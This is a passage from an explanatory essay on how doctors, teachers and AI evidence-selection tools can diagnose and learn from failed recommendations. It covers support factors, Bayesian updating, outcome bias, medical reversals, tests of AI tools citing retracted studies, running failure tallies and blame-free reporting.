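These causes can look identical in a single case. To tell them apart, the doctor has to find out what the patient actually took, look at other cases or go back to the literature.

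| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Over many similar cases, the action fails about as often as the studies predict |
| Wrong studies | It fails too often even in cases like those in the studies, and better studies contradict the old ones |
| Contrary studies left out | It fails too often even in cases like those in the studies, and a separate search finds older studies that contradict the answer |
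| Poor fit | It fails too often only in cases that differ from those in the studies |
| Poor execution | People did something other than what the studies tested, and the action works where they do it properly |

Wrong studies and missing studies have the same effect on patients, so telling them apart requires a new search rather than more patient follow-up. If the search finds a contrary trial that was available when the doctor asked, a better system could have prevented the failure. If it finds none, the profession may have to wait for better trials.

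Execution is usually the easiest to check. A doctor can ask about missed doses, and a teacher can count how many of the planned reading sessions took place. But poor execution can be hard to separate from poor fit. A patient who stops taking a drug because it makes them dizzy has not followed the recommendation, but many similar patients would do the same.

When an intervention fails, chance is the hardest cause to establish and the most comfortable to assume, because nobody then has to change anything. Lawyers can find the cause more easily than teachers, since a court that rejects an argument usually gives its reasons, while a teacher sees only that the pupil still reads slowly.

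### Programmes that worked in one place and failed in another

Poor fit is easy to miss because it can occur even when every study is correct. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) distinguishes the claim that a programme works somewhere, which a good randomised trial can establish, from the claim that "it will work for us". Her main example is a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that aimed to reduce child malnutrition by providing food for young children and teaching mothers about nutrition. It covered rural areas with about 9 million people. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes there.

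Bangladesh then copied the programme. After six years, Save the Children UK found malnutrition just as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it. Caregivers in the programme areas knew more about looking after children, so poor teaching was not the main problem, but they often could not use what they knew. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and a mother who lives with her mother-in-law often has little say over how the household shares its food. Many families also gave the child the programme's food in place of the usual meal and gave that meal to someone else.

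Cartwright concludes that the two countries may well have shared a principle more abstract than "feed the children and teach the mothers". Under that principle, children do better when they get extra food and when whoever controls their meals understands nutrition and puts the children first. Handing out food and teaching mothers achieved this in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh.

Such an explanation is easier to find after a failure than before it, but a later project in Bangladesh gives it some support. *Admissible evidence in the court of development evaluation* reports that the project cut stunting among children aged 6 to 24 months by about 4.5 percentage points a year, and attributes this partly to the project's work on gender inequality. The project also tackled poverty and sanitation, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from giving women more power.

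Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, who wrote a book on evidence-based policy together, call the things that must be in place for an action to work its support factors. A simple equation shows why they matter:

Y = a + bX + W.

Here Y is a person's outcome, X is 1 if they get the programme and 0 if they don't, a is their starting level, and W covers all the other causes. The programme's effect on that person is b, which depends on the support factors. A trial estimates only the average of b over the people in it.

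Suppose a reading programme raises a pupil's score by 10 points if the pupil has someone to practise with at home, and otherwise has no effect. The average gain is 8 points in a trial where 80% of pupils have such a person, but 2 points in a school where 20% do. If a teacher at that school reads in a summary that the programme "raises scores by 8 points", the figure is accurate for the trial but wrong for the school. It is also wrong for every pupil there, since each gains either 10 points or none.

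Class size is the other well-known example, and it has the advantage of several follow-ups. Tennessee's Project STAR, which started in 1985, randomly assigned young pupils in 79 schools to classes of 22 to 25 or of 13 to 17. Small classes raised reading and maths scores by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 57th percentile. At least 23 other states later cut class sizes, according to von Hippel and Wagner, in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*

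| Programme | Did classes shrink? | Did scores rise? | Likeliest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project STAR, Tennessee | Yes, from about 23 to 15 | Yes | – |
| California, from 1996 | Yes, from 30 to 20 | No | Poor fit |
| Florida, from 2002 | Yes, to 18 in the youngest classes | No | Unclear |
| Project Challenge, Tennessee, from 1989 | Apparently not | No | Poor execution |

California passed its law in the spring of 1996 and had widely reduced class sizes by the autumn. In *Will Your Policy Work?*, Cartwright points out that this required 18,400 more teachers and as many more rooms. Tennessee already had enough of both for its experiment. California hired many poorly qualified teachers, the weakest of whom often ended up in the poorest schools, and took over rooms used for other kinds of learning. Von Hippel and Wagner cite an estimate that smaller classes raised scores by 0.1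 standard deviations, but that the new teachers cancelled the gain.

Cartwright argues that before acting, California needed to list what small classes require and check whether it had those things, rather than run more trials. The state had about 65,700 of these classes, so officials could have calculated the shortage of teachers in advance. The argument is convincing for California but less so for Florida, where inexperienced teachers do not seem to have been the problem. Some other support factor may have been missing there, or the effect found in Project STAR may be less general than its supporters hoped.

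The Tennessee follow-up failed in a different way. After the experiment, the state gave its 17 poorest districts money to cut classes to 15 pupils. Von Hippel and Wagner found no evidence that scores rose, but also no sign that classes had shrunk. The districts seem to have taken the money without hiring the teachers. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that small classes don't help poor pupils, even though hardly any of these pupils appear to have been in one.

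A support factor can also be the absence of something harmful. Cartwright describes a worry among British social workers about pressing fathers to attend parenting classes. In most families this should leave the child with better-informed parents. But in a community where being pressed to attend publicly humiliates the father, he may become violent, possibly towards the child. A social worker who reads that a parenting programme works "on average" would want to know how the families in the trials came to attend.

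### How much one failure should change

A practitioner who has ruled out poor execution and poor fit still has to decide how far to trust the recommendation. Suppose that a treatment fails in 30% of cases if the recommendation is sound and in 60% if it is not, and that the doctor starts out 90% sure that it is sound. The odds are then 9 to 1. Each failure halves them, because 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and each success multiplies them by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75:

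odds that it is sound = 9 × 0.5^(failures) × 1.75^(successes).

| What happened | Odds that it is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No cases yet | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One failure | 9 to 2 | 82% |
| Five failures in a row | 9 to 32 | 22% |
| 50 failures in 100 cases | about 1 to 88 | 1% |

After one failure, the doctor should still be fairly confident in the recommendation. Giving up the treatment at that point would be a mistake about four times out of five. Five failures in a row would justify serious doubt, but even an unsound recommendation produces such a run only 8% of the time. If the recommendation is unsound, a doctor with five patients is more likely to see something like three failures and two successes. That result leaves the probability that the recommendation is sound at 78%, so the doctor would still have good reason to follow it.

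A profession can learn much faster by pooling its results. With these numbers, it typically takes about 27 cases to lower confidence in an unsound recommendation from 90% to 5%. A doctor who sees four such patients a year needs almost seven years. A thousand such doctors treat that many patients in two and a half days, but then have to wait for the outcomes.

The pooled cases must include successes as well as failures. If a sound recommendation fails in 30 out of 100 cases and doctors report only those 30, the formula will show that the recommendation is almost certainly unsound. The doctors must also have followed the same recommendation, which is harder to establish when a selection system composes a new answer each time.

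Adding more cases does not correct for differences between patients. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, notes that doctors learn from experience mostly by observation, since it would be unethical to prescribe a drug just to see whether it works. Patients who get a treatment may therefore be sicker, or healthier, than those who don't. If doctors gave the blood thinner mainly to their frailest patients, a sound recommendation might still fail in 50 of 100 cases.

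A pool can reveal such differences if doctors record enough about each case. Suppose 60 of the 100 patients had healthy kidneys, and the treatment failed in 18 of them, which is the expected 30%. The other 40 had failing kidneys, and it failed in 32 of them, or 80%. The total is still 50 failures, but the most likely explanation is poor fit, and the recommendation remains a good one for most patients. If the failures had come mostly from two clinics, poor execution would be the first thing to check.

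### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

Having enough cases does not guarantee that practitioners learn from them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with people who said they were physicians, 105 in one and 118 in the other. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

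The labels were false because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
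|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the effective drug, the false label did harm by keeping patients from treatment. The average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients in the "less sensitive" group, which would have meant about five fewer recoveries. With the useless drug, physicians wrongly believed that it worked and that it worked better in one group.

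Vinas and colleagues suggest that the label determined whom the physicians treated, and so what they saw. With the useless drug, an average physician would have seen roughly these results:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled highly sensitive | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 |
| Labelled less sensitive | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 |

All four recovery rates are about 70%, so anyone who compares them can see that neither the drug nor the label made a difference. But a physician who remembers only the patients who got better after treatment will recall 16 in one group and 8 in the other, and the label will seem right. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it higher, especially in the "less sensitive" group (a correlation of 0.57). This fits the explanation that they relied on remembered recoveries but does not prove it, because physicians who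 already believed in the drug would have used it more.

The same thing could happen if doctors give every patient the treatment that a selection system recommends, because they will see many recoveries and no untreated patients.

Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. They relied on participants' own reports of their profession. In practice, doctors know something about the disease, can look at a patient's history, and have more options than giving or withholding one drug. The participants also were not told whether anyone had tested the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so trusting the label at first may have been sensible. That defence is weaker for the ratings, because the physicians gave them after seeing all 60 outcomes.

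The experiments also had no group that saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human expert, so they cannot show that the AI's involvement made anything worse. Earlier research had found that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and an earlier study by the same team found similar results among members of the public. The experiments do show that a false label can make physicians see a difference between two groups of patients that responded identically.

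### People who give up on a system after an error

Forecasting experiments have found almost the opposite reaction. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five of them, with about 2,400 participants in all. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They all then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

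The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business school task, and about twice as large in ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own errors did not make people less willing to bet on themselves.

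Some loss of confidence is reasonable in people who had expected a nearly perfect model. But among those who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, and even they mostly chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. In the first experiment, people who had seen both were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most of those who were equally confident bet on themselves. This is like a doctor who stops using a tool after it makes 10 errors in 100 cases, even though the doctor made 25 in the same cases.

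Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer one explanation, that people assume algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. That assumption is only partly true of selection systems, because developers can correct the systems.

Later research has qualified the finding. A series of experiments, including a direct replication, suggests that blatant mistakes put people off more than equally large ones that are harder to spot. Participants also avoided a person they had seen make a blatant mistake, so the reaction may not be specific to machines. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on chatbot use, adds that people who see a chatbot make an error may change how they use it instead of giving it up.

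General dislike of AI also seems weaker than the early experiments suggested. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers had a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied with the setting and was changing quickly. MIT Sloan reports another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Many patients would probably say that medicine does call for it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people judged answers to economic questions from economists or chatbots. But this experiment did not test how people react after seeing a chatbot fail, which is the situation Dietvorst and colleagues studied.

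The physicians who trusted false labels and the forecasters who abandoned a good model had different kinds of feedback. The forecasters saw each prediction next to the right answer, so every error was obvious. The physicians could detect a false label only by comparing recovery rates across 60 cases, because some patients of every kind recover and some don't. If this explains why the two groups reacted differently, practitioners will tend to overreact to an obvious mistake, such as an overruled case in a list of rulings. They will also tend to overlook a recommendation that fails slightly too often, though this kind of error may well do more harm.

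People can learn from errors when the feedback is immediate and repeated. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI that gave a confidence level with each answer. When the AI was overconfident, its wrong answers changed people's basic trust in it more than its right answers did (estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). This makes sense because a confident mistake is the best evidence of overconfidence. A social worker who recommends a parenting programme may wait a year for a single result.

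### Judging a decision by its outcome

People also tend to rate an individual decision as worse once they know it ended badly, an error called outcome bias. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. They described medical decisions to students, including one to operate on a man with heart disease, and varied only whether the patient lived or died. Students rated the decision as better when the patient lived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

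Experts judge decisions by their outcomes too. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney, 112 anaesthetists reviewed cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions with identical care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was roughly 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

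A doctor can learn from outcomes without being biased by them. In the earlier calculation, one failure rightly lowered confidence in the recommendation from 90% to 82%, because the doctor was not certain it was sound. It would be outcome bias to conclude that the doctor should have known better at the time, when 90% was a reasonable estimate. However terrible a patient's death is, it justifies a drop of more than 8 points only if death was much less likely under a sound recommendation than under an unsound one.

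Outcome bias also leads people to overlook bad recommendations that happen to turn out well, and few hospitals meet to review why a patient recovered. In the example, an unsound recommendation still succeeds in 40% of cases. Each success raises the doctor's confidence, the first from 90% to 94%.

A bad outcome may also lead people to look for the cause in the wrong place. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 219 people judged an expert who had worked with AI support. When the expert failed, people trusted the expert less on all three measures, but their trust in the AI did not clearly change. The researchers did not test whether the two reactions differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. If colleagues react the same way to a failed treatment, they will question the doctor and may never check what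 the system is recommending to everyone else.

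## How practice should change after failures

If colleagues reviewing the stroke question only the doctor, they may overlook other things that need to change. A failure can justify revising the patient's treatment, the doctor's habits, the selection system or the evidence the system draws on. These revisions affect very different numbers of people, so they call for different amounts of evidence.

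### Four things that can change

After a failure, professionals need the least evidence to change their approach to that one case. A patient who has had a stroke while taking a blood thinner may well have another, so the doctor should reconsider the treatment and look at the heart procedure that the tool left out, even if the original recommendation was sound. When a mother stops attending a parenting programme, a social worker can move her to a different one without deciding whether the first works for anyone else.

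A single bad outcome should lower a practitioner's confidence in a recommendation only slightly, so it rarely justifies a new habit, which would affect all their later cases. A fault in how they reached the decision can justify a new habit immediately. For example, a doctor who realises they left a patient's failing kidneys out of their question to the system should mention such conditions from then on, even if the patient stayed well.

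To justify changing the selection system, someone has to show that it left out or misreported a study it could have used. One clear omission is enough to justify correcting the affected answer, but changing how the system ranks studies requires a test on many questions, because a change that brings in one missing trial may push out others.

Withdrawing a recommendation for everyone requires better studies or pooled results from many patients like those in the original trials. Practitioners who withdraw one on their own after a few bad cases will often abandon good treatments. But professions have kept bad treatments for decades because each failure looked like an isolated case.

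### Drugs that worked on the monitor

The best-known reversal concerns drugs for irregular heartbeat. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

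In 1989, investigators stopped giving patients two of the trial drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

Doctors could hardly have learned this from their own patients. The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The heart monitor showed that the drug was working, and a doctor would naturally have blamed the death on the patient's heart disease.

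### How common reversals are

Two American doctors, Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, have worked on two large surveys of reversals. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers ten years of one leading journal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials for *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

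| Survey | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These figures do not mean that between an eighth and two-fifths of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts and leading journals favor surprising results. A reversal in these surveys also means only that a practice did no better than an older or lesser alternative. For example, hospitals gave stroke patients long compression stockings to prevent blood clots, but clots formed in 10.0% of patients with the stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events were more common with the stockings (5% against 1%). Herrera-Perez and colleagues found systematic reviews confirming 53%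 of their reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

### How slowly doctors give up a practice

A practice can continue after a trial discredits it. In 2001 a trial at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, suggested that keeping intensive-care patients' blood sugar within a narrow range saved lives. In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, showed that the practice increased deaths. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, tracked its use through both trials in the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units.

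Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the narrow range. That share then grew by about 1.7% of its value every quarter, and it did not fall after NICE-SUGAR. Dangerously low blood sugar became 22% less common immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so doctors may have read the new trial as a reason to be more careful rather than to stop. The researchers had to infer what doctors were aiming for from each patient's most extreme reading on the first day, which is a rough guide. *Developing a framework to guide the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* describes a similar case, in which doctors kept giving patients albumin, a blood protein, after trials had found no benefit for most of them and harm for those with brain injuries.

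Social programmes can be just as hard to stop. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten visiting teenagers out of crime, in a programme called Scared Straight. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards. The documentary had no comparison group, but more than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme, according to *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013).

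Randomised trials suggest instead that these programmes increase offending. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* covers nine trials with 946 young people, almost all male. In the seven trials with usable data, the programmes multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of similar teenagers would offend without a programme, about 42% would offend after one, so a social worker would still see most participants stay out of trouble.

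The trials took place between 1967 and 1992, and some later programmes are gentler, but the research gave governments no reason to expand them. In 2003, the year after the review first appeared, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to arrange prison tours for pupils at risk of committing crimes. Petrosino and colleagues think such programmes stay popular because they cost very little and fit a common belief in getting tough. Neither reason depends on whether the programmes work, so another trial would probably not have changed many minds.

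### Do selection systems correct themselves?

A selection system could shorten these delays. If it ranks a new trial highly, practitioners will see that trial the next time they ask, without having to follow the journals. But it would also spread mistakes faster. The Leuven trial took place at a single hospital, and its slow uptake limited the harm. A system that had recommended the trial's method to every intensive care unit within weeks would have exposed far more patients to it in the seven years before NICE-SUGAR.

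Retractions are an easy test of whether systems keep up with changes in the evidence, because a journal that retracts an article states publicly that readers should no longer rely on it. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, ranging from a request for an overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any article. OpenEvidence, which could answer only about some of the articles, gave good overviews but did poorly when asked directly about retractions.

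These tests took place between June and September 2025, so current versions may do better. MIT Technology Review ran a similar test in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers, and four research tools each cited between 5 and 18 of the papers without a warning. According to beSpacific, some of the companies have since taken steps to fix this.

Models have trouble with retractions partly because their training text lacks the corrections. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that one public collection of scientific text contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Gracia also tested five models on pairs of passages from EU law, one with an error and one with the official correction. One French text, for example, said employers had to keep certain records for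 at least one year instead of two. The models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When a label gave each version's date and identified the correction, the four larger models chose the correction at least 99% of the time.

Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools in this field, and an AI model did almost all the checking. The labels also made the task easy. However, *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with outdated documents. Models' answers changed only modestly when the date changed, but sharply when the text made clear at what point the evidence had stopped being valid.

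Companies can fix much of the retraction problem by attaching a label to each retracted article. Reversals are harder to label because journals do not retract an honest trial when a better one contradicts it, so someone has to judge that the older trial no longer applies. Letting a model search for newer material is not a reliable substitute for that judgment. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), one set of research tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current medical knowledge by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by 3.2.

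### A running tally of failures

Hospitals can notice that a treatment is failing too often without waiting for a new trial. Statisticians already monitor surgeons with a running tally known as a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Take the earlier example of a treatment that fails in 30% of cases if the recommendation is sound and in 60% if it is not. Each failure adds ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 to the tally, and each success subtracts ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56. These are the logarithms of the factors by which a failure or a success changed the odds in the earlier calculation. The tally never falls below zero:

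new tally = max(0, old tally + 0.69) after a failure,

new tally = max(0, old tally − 0.56) after a success.

If the alarm level is 4, six failures in a row set off the alarm, because they bring the tally to 4.16. A mixture of failures and successes can also set it off, but takes longer.

Without the floor at zero, a treatment's past successes could delay the alarm when it starts to fail. Fifty successes in a row would take the tally to −28, and it would then take 47 failures in a row to reach the alarm level. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated a surgeon whose patients die at the expected rate of 10% for about 90 operations, and who then loses six in a row. A tally with a floor raised the alarm every time, while a popular chart without one did so in 32% of the simulations.

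With the numbers above, a sound treatment will set off the alarm by chance about once in every 500 cases. If the failure rate is 60%, the alarm comes after about 19 cases. Raising the level from 4 to 5 makes false alarms roughly a third as common but delays a real alarm by about five cases.

Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat four such patients a year and keep their own tallies. Together they would have about eight false alarms a year. With a shared tally, they would detect a problem much sooner, as in the earlier calculation, and could also set a much higher alarm level. At a level of 8, they would have a false alarm about once in seven years and still detect the problem after about 40 patients.

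The tally also has to allow for how ill the patients are. Otherwise a hospital that takes the sickest patients would keep setting off the alarm. In Steiner and Woodall's version, which is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 5% expected risk adds 0.64 to the tally, while that of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29.

### What a failure report should contain

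An alarm shows that a treatment is failing more often than expected, but finding out why requires a record of how each doctor decided to use it. For the patient who had a stroke, a useful report might look like this.

| What to record | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | "Which blood thinner?" | Whether the question ruled out other treatments |
| Studies shown | A guideline and three trials | Whether the doctor could have noticed a problem |
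| Studies available but not shown | A trial in patients with failing kidneys | Whether the system missed something |
| Reasons for the decision | Reduced dose because of the recent bleed | Whether the doctor considered the patient's situation |
| Outcome | Stroke after four months, no missed doses | Whether to suspect the treatment or how the patient took it |

The doctor should write down the reasons for a decision before the outcome is known, because after a patient has had a stroke it is hard to remember honestly what seemed sensible beforehand. The doctor should keep the same record for cases that turn out well, or the tally will be misleading.

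Only the system can record most of the studies, because nobody can reliably recreate its answer a year later. It would have to save the answer, its version number and a list of everything it retrieved, including studies it left out of the answer. A librarian would have to search separately for studies it never retrieved.

Some of this exists already. OpenEvidence evidently keeps doctors' questions, since researchers analysed 271 million of them. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a prototype for patients who have left hospital. It links every claim in an answer to its source so that a doctor can check it later. But there seems to be no public evidence that any widely used tool shows doctors which studies it retrieved and left out, or connects its answers to what happened to patients. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who uses OpenEvidence, told Spichak that medicine has no framework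 for continuing to evaluate these tools. The company now offers to build its tool into hospitals' patient records, which could make it much easier to connect answers to outcomes, because the question and the outcome would be in the same place.

### When everyone follows the recommendation

Even perfect records may not reveal a bad recommendation if everyone follows it. The tally compares a treatment's actual failure rate with the rate that the studies predict. If a blood thinner fails in 30% of cases, as predicted, the tally shows no problem, even if the heart procedure would have failed in only 20%. Nobody will find out that the procedure works better as long as every patient gets the drug.

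van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how following a system can even make it look better while it harms patients. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts who will live longest and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond best to it.

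In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When the hospital treated everyone, the two groups' survival rates were 20 percentage points apart. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours don't get radiotherapy, and the gap is 40 points. The model therefore separates the groups better than before, but 20 more patients in every 100 with fast-growing tumours die within six months. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would consider the model a success.

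Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors prevent many of those attacks, its predictions will look worse because it helped. These examples concern systems that predict outcomes, not ones that select evidence, but both kinds can influence who gets which treatment. Comparing similar patients who got different treatments is the way to learn whether that influence helps.

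### Randomised comparisons and recorded departures

The most reliable way to get such a comparison is to assign treatments at random. Doctors can do this ethically when nobody knows which treatment is better (equipoise). A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment may never be personally uncertain. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* recounts how the ethicist Benjamin Freedman addressed this problem in 1987 by arguing that genuine uncertainty in the community of experts is what matters. Heavy reliance on one selection system could make that standard less useful, since experts might agree only because they all read the same confident answer.

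Hospitals can now build random assignment into patient records. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes software, first developed at the University of California, San Francisco, that randomly assigns patients or doctors when a doctor places an order. The University of California's Los Angeles hospitals used it to test an alert against repeating a blood sugar test too soon. After three months the alert had clearly cut unnecessary tests, so the hospitals turned it on for everyone. Randomizing a choice between blood thinners would be much harder than testing this alert, because patients would have to understand and accept that chance decides their treatment.

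A selection system could also vary what it recommends. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) analyses a design that randomly assigns cases to different recommendation rules and then uses, for each type of case, the recommendation that led to the best results. Practitioners can still reject the recommendations. The calculation is valid only if people respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. That may not be true if one rule gives strange advice and doctors stop trusting the system.

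Random comparisons need large groups when the difference is small. To have an 80% chance of telling a 25% failure rate from a 30% one, researchers need about 1,250 patients in each group. At least half of funded trials miss their recruitment targets, according to *Patient and clinician perspectives on clinical trials in transplant failure*. Courts cannot assign rulings at random, so lawyers will have to learn mostly from colleagues who argue against the usual position.

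Doctors who depart from a recommendation also create a comparison with those who follow it, at no extra cost. *Mind the Gap* (2023) shows how researchers can use such variation when an algorithm's recommendation is fixed but people's decisions differ. The comparison is difficult because doctors usually depart from a recommendation when the patient is unusual. If doctors record their reasons, researchers can distinguish patients who were too frail for the recommended drug from those whose doctors simply preferred a different one.

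Experience with drug warnings suggests that many doctors will record little about the reasons for their decisions. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined over four million warnings that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain the decision. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed themselves, 68% were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

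Systems may get better answers if they ask doctors less often why they departed from a recommendation. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a single alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, doctors typed 98 comments. Common themes were that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that another doctor was responsible, or that the recommendation was wrong. A system could ask for a reason only when the stakes are high or the evidence is weak. Recorded departures are too prone to bias to show which treatment is better, but they are an easy way to find questions worth testing in a randomised trial.

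### Reporting without blame

Practitioners have little reason to report a failure honestly if the report may end their career. American aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A hospital system with five sites tried something similar with AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 professionals who used or oversaw an AI tool for planning radiotherapy. The researchers added a log of who changed a plan, what they changed, when and why. Clinicians could see the log but managers could not, users could hide their names, and the hospital kept it separate from measures of performance. Clinicians considered this "safe enough". The researchers did not compare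 it with a log that managers could read, so it is unclear how much the protection mattered.

Critics can reasonably object that blame-free reporting weakens accountability. A careless doctor could report repeated failures without facing consequences, and patients might never learn what went wrong. The objection is weaker if accountability includes a duty to explain decisions, because a doctor who writes a good failure report has explained the decision. Punishing doctors for bad outcomes also punishes them for bad luck, and gives them a reason to follow the system even when they have good grounds not to.

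The objection is much stronger when a doctor is reckless or keeps making the same mistake. Hospitals can deal with most such cases by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. Managers could not use the report against the doctor, but they could still investigate a complaint using the patient's records, and the patient would still be entitled to an explanation. Some careless doctors would probably escape notice for longer under this arrangement. That is worth accepting if the reports reveal faults that affect thousands of other patients, but not if the hospital collects reports and never acts on them.

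Protection for practitioners need not extend to the company that runs the system, however the law assigns liability. If reports show that the system's answers left out an important trial, the company should correct them and publish what was wrong. It should also notify every doctor who received one of those answers, as a carmaker notifies owners in a recall, because patients may still be taking the drug concerned.

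## Who answers for a failed recommendation

Even after a company corrects a faulty answer and warns the doctors who received it, the question of who answers to the patient remains. The patient who had the stroke may want an explanation, money, or an assurance that the doctor will not repeat the mistake. Different institutions handle these demands, and they look for different kinds of fault.

### Blame, discipline and liability

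Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. Professional discipline is about whether someone is fit to practise, so a licensing body can act before anyone comes to harm. Legal liability is mostly about who pays. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury.

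Someone can be answerable in one of these ways but not the others. A doctor who copies a tool's answers into prescriptions for a year without reading them, and by luck harms nobody, deserves blame and may lose their licence, but no patient has grounds to sue. A hospital usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong.

### Harms that nobody could foresee

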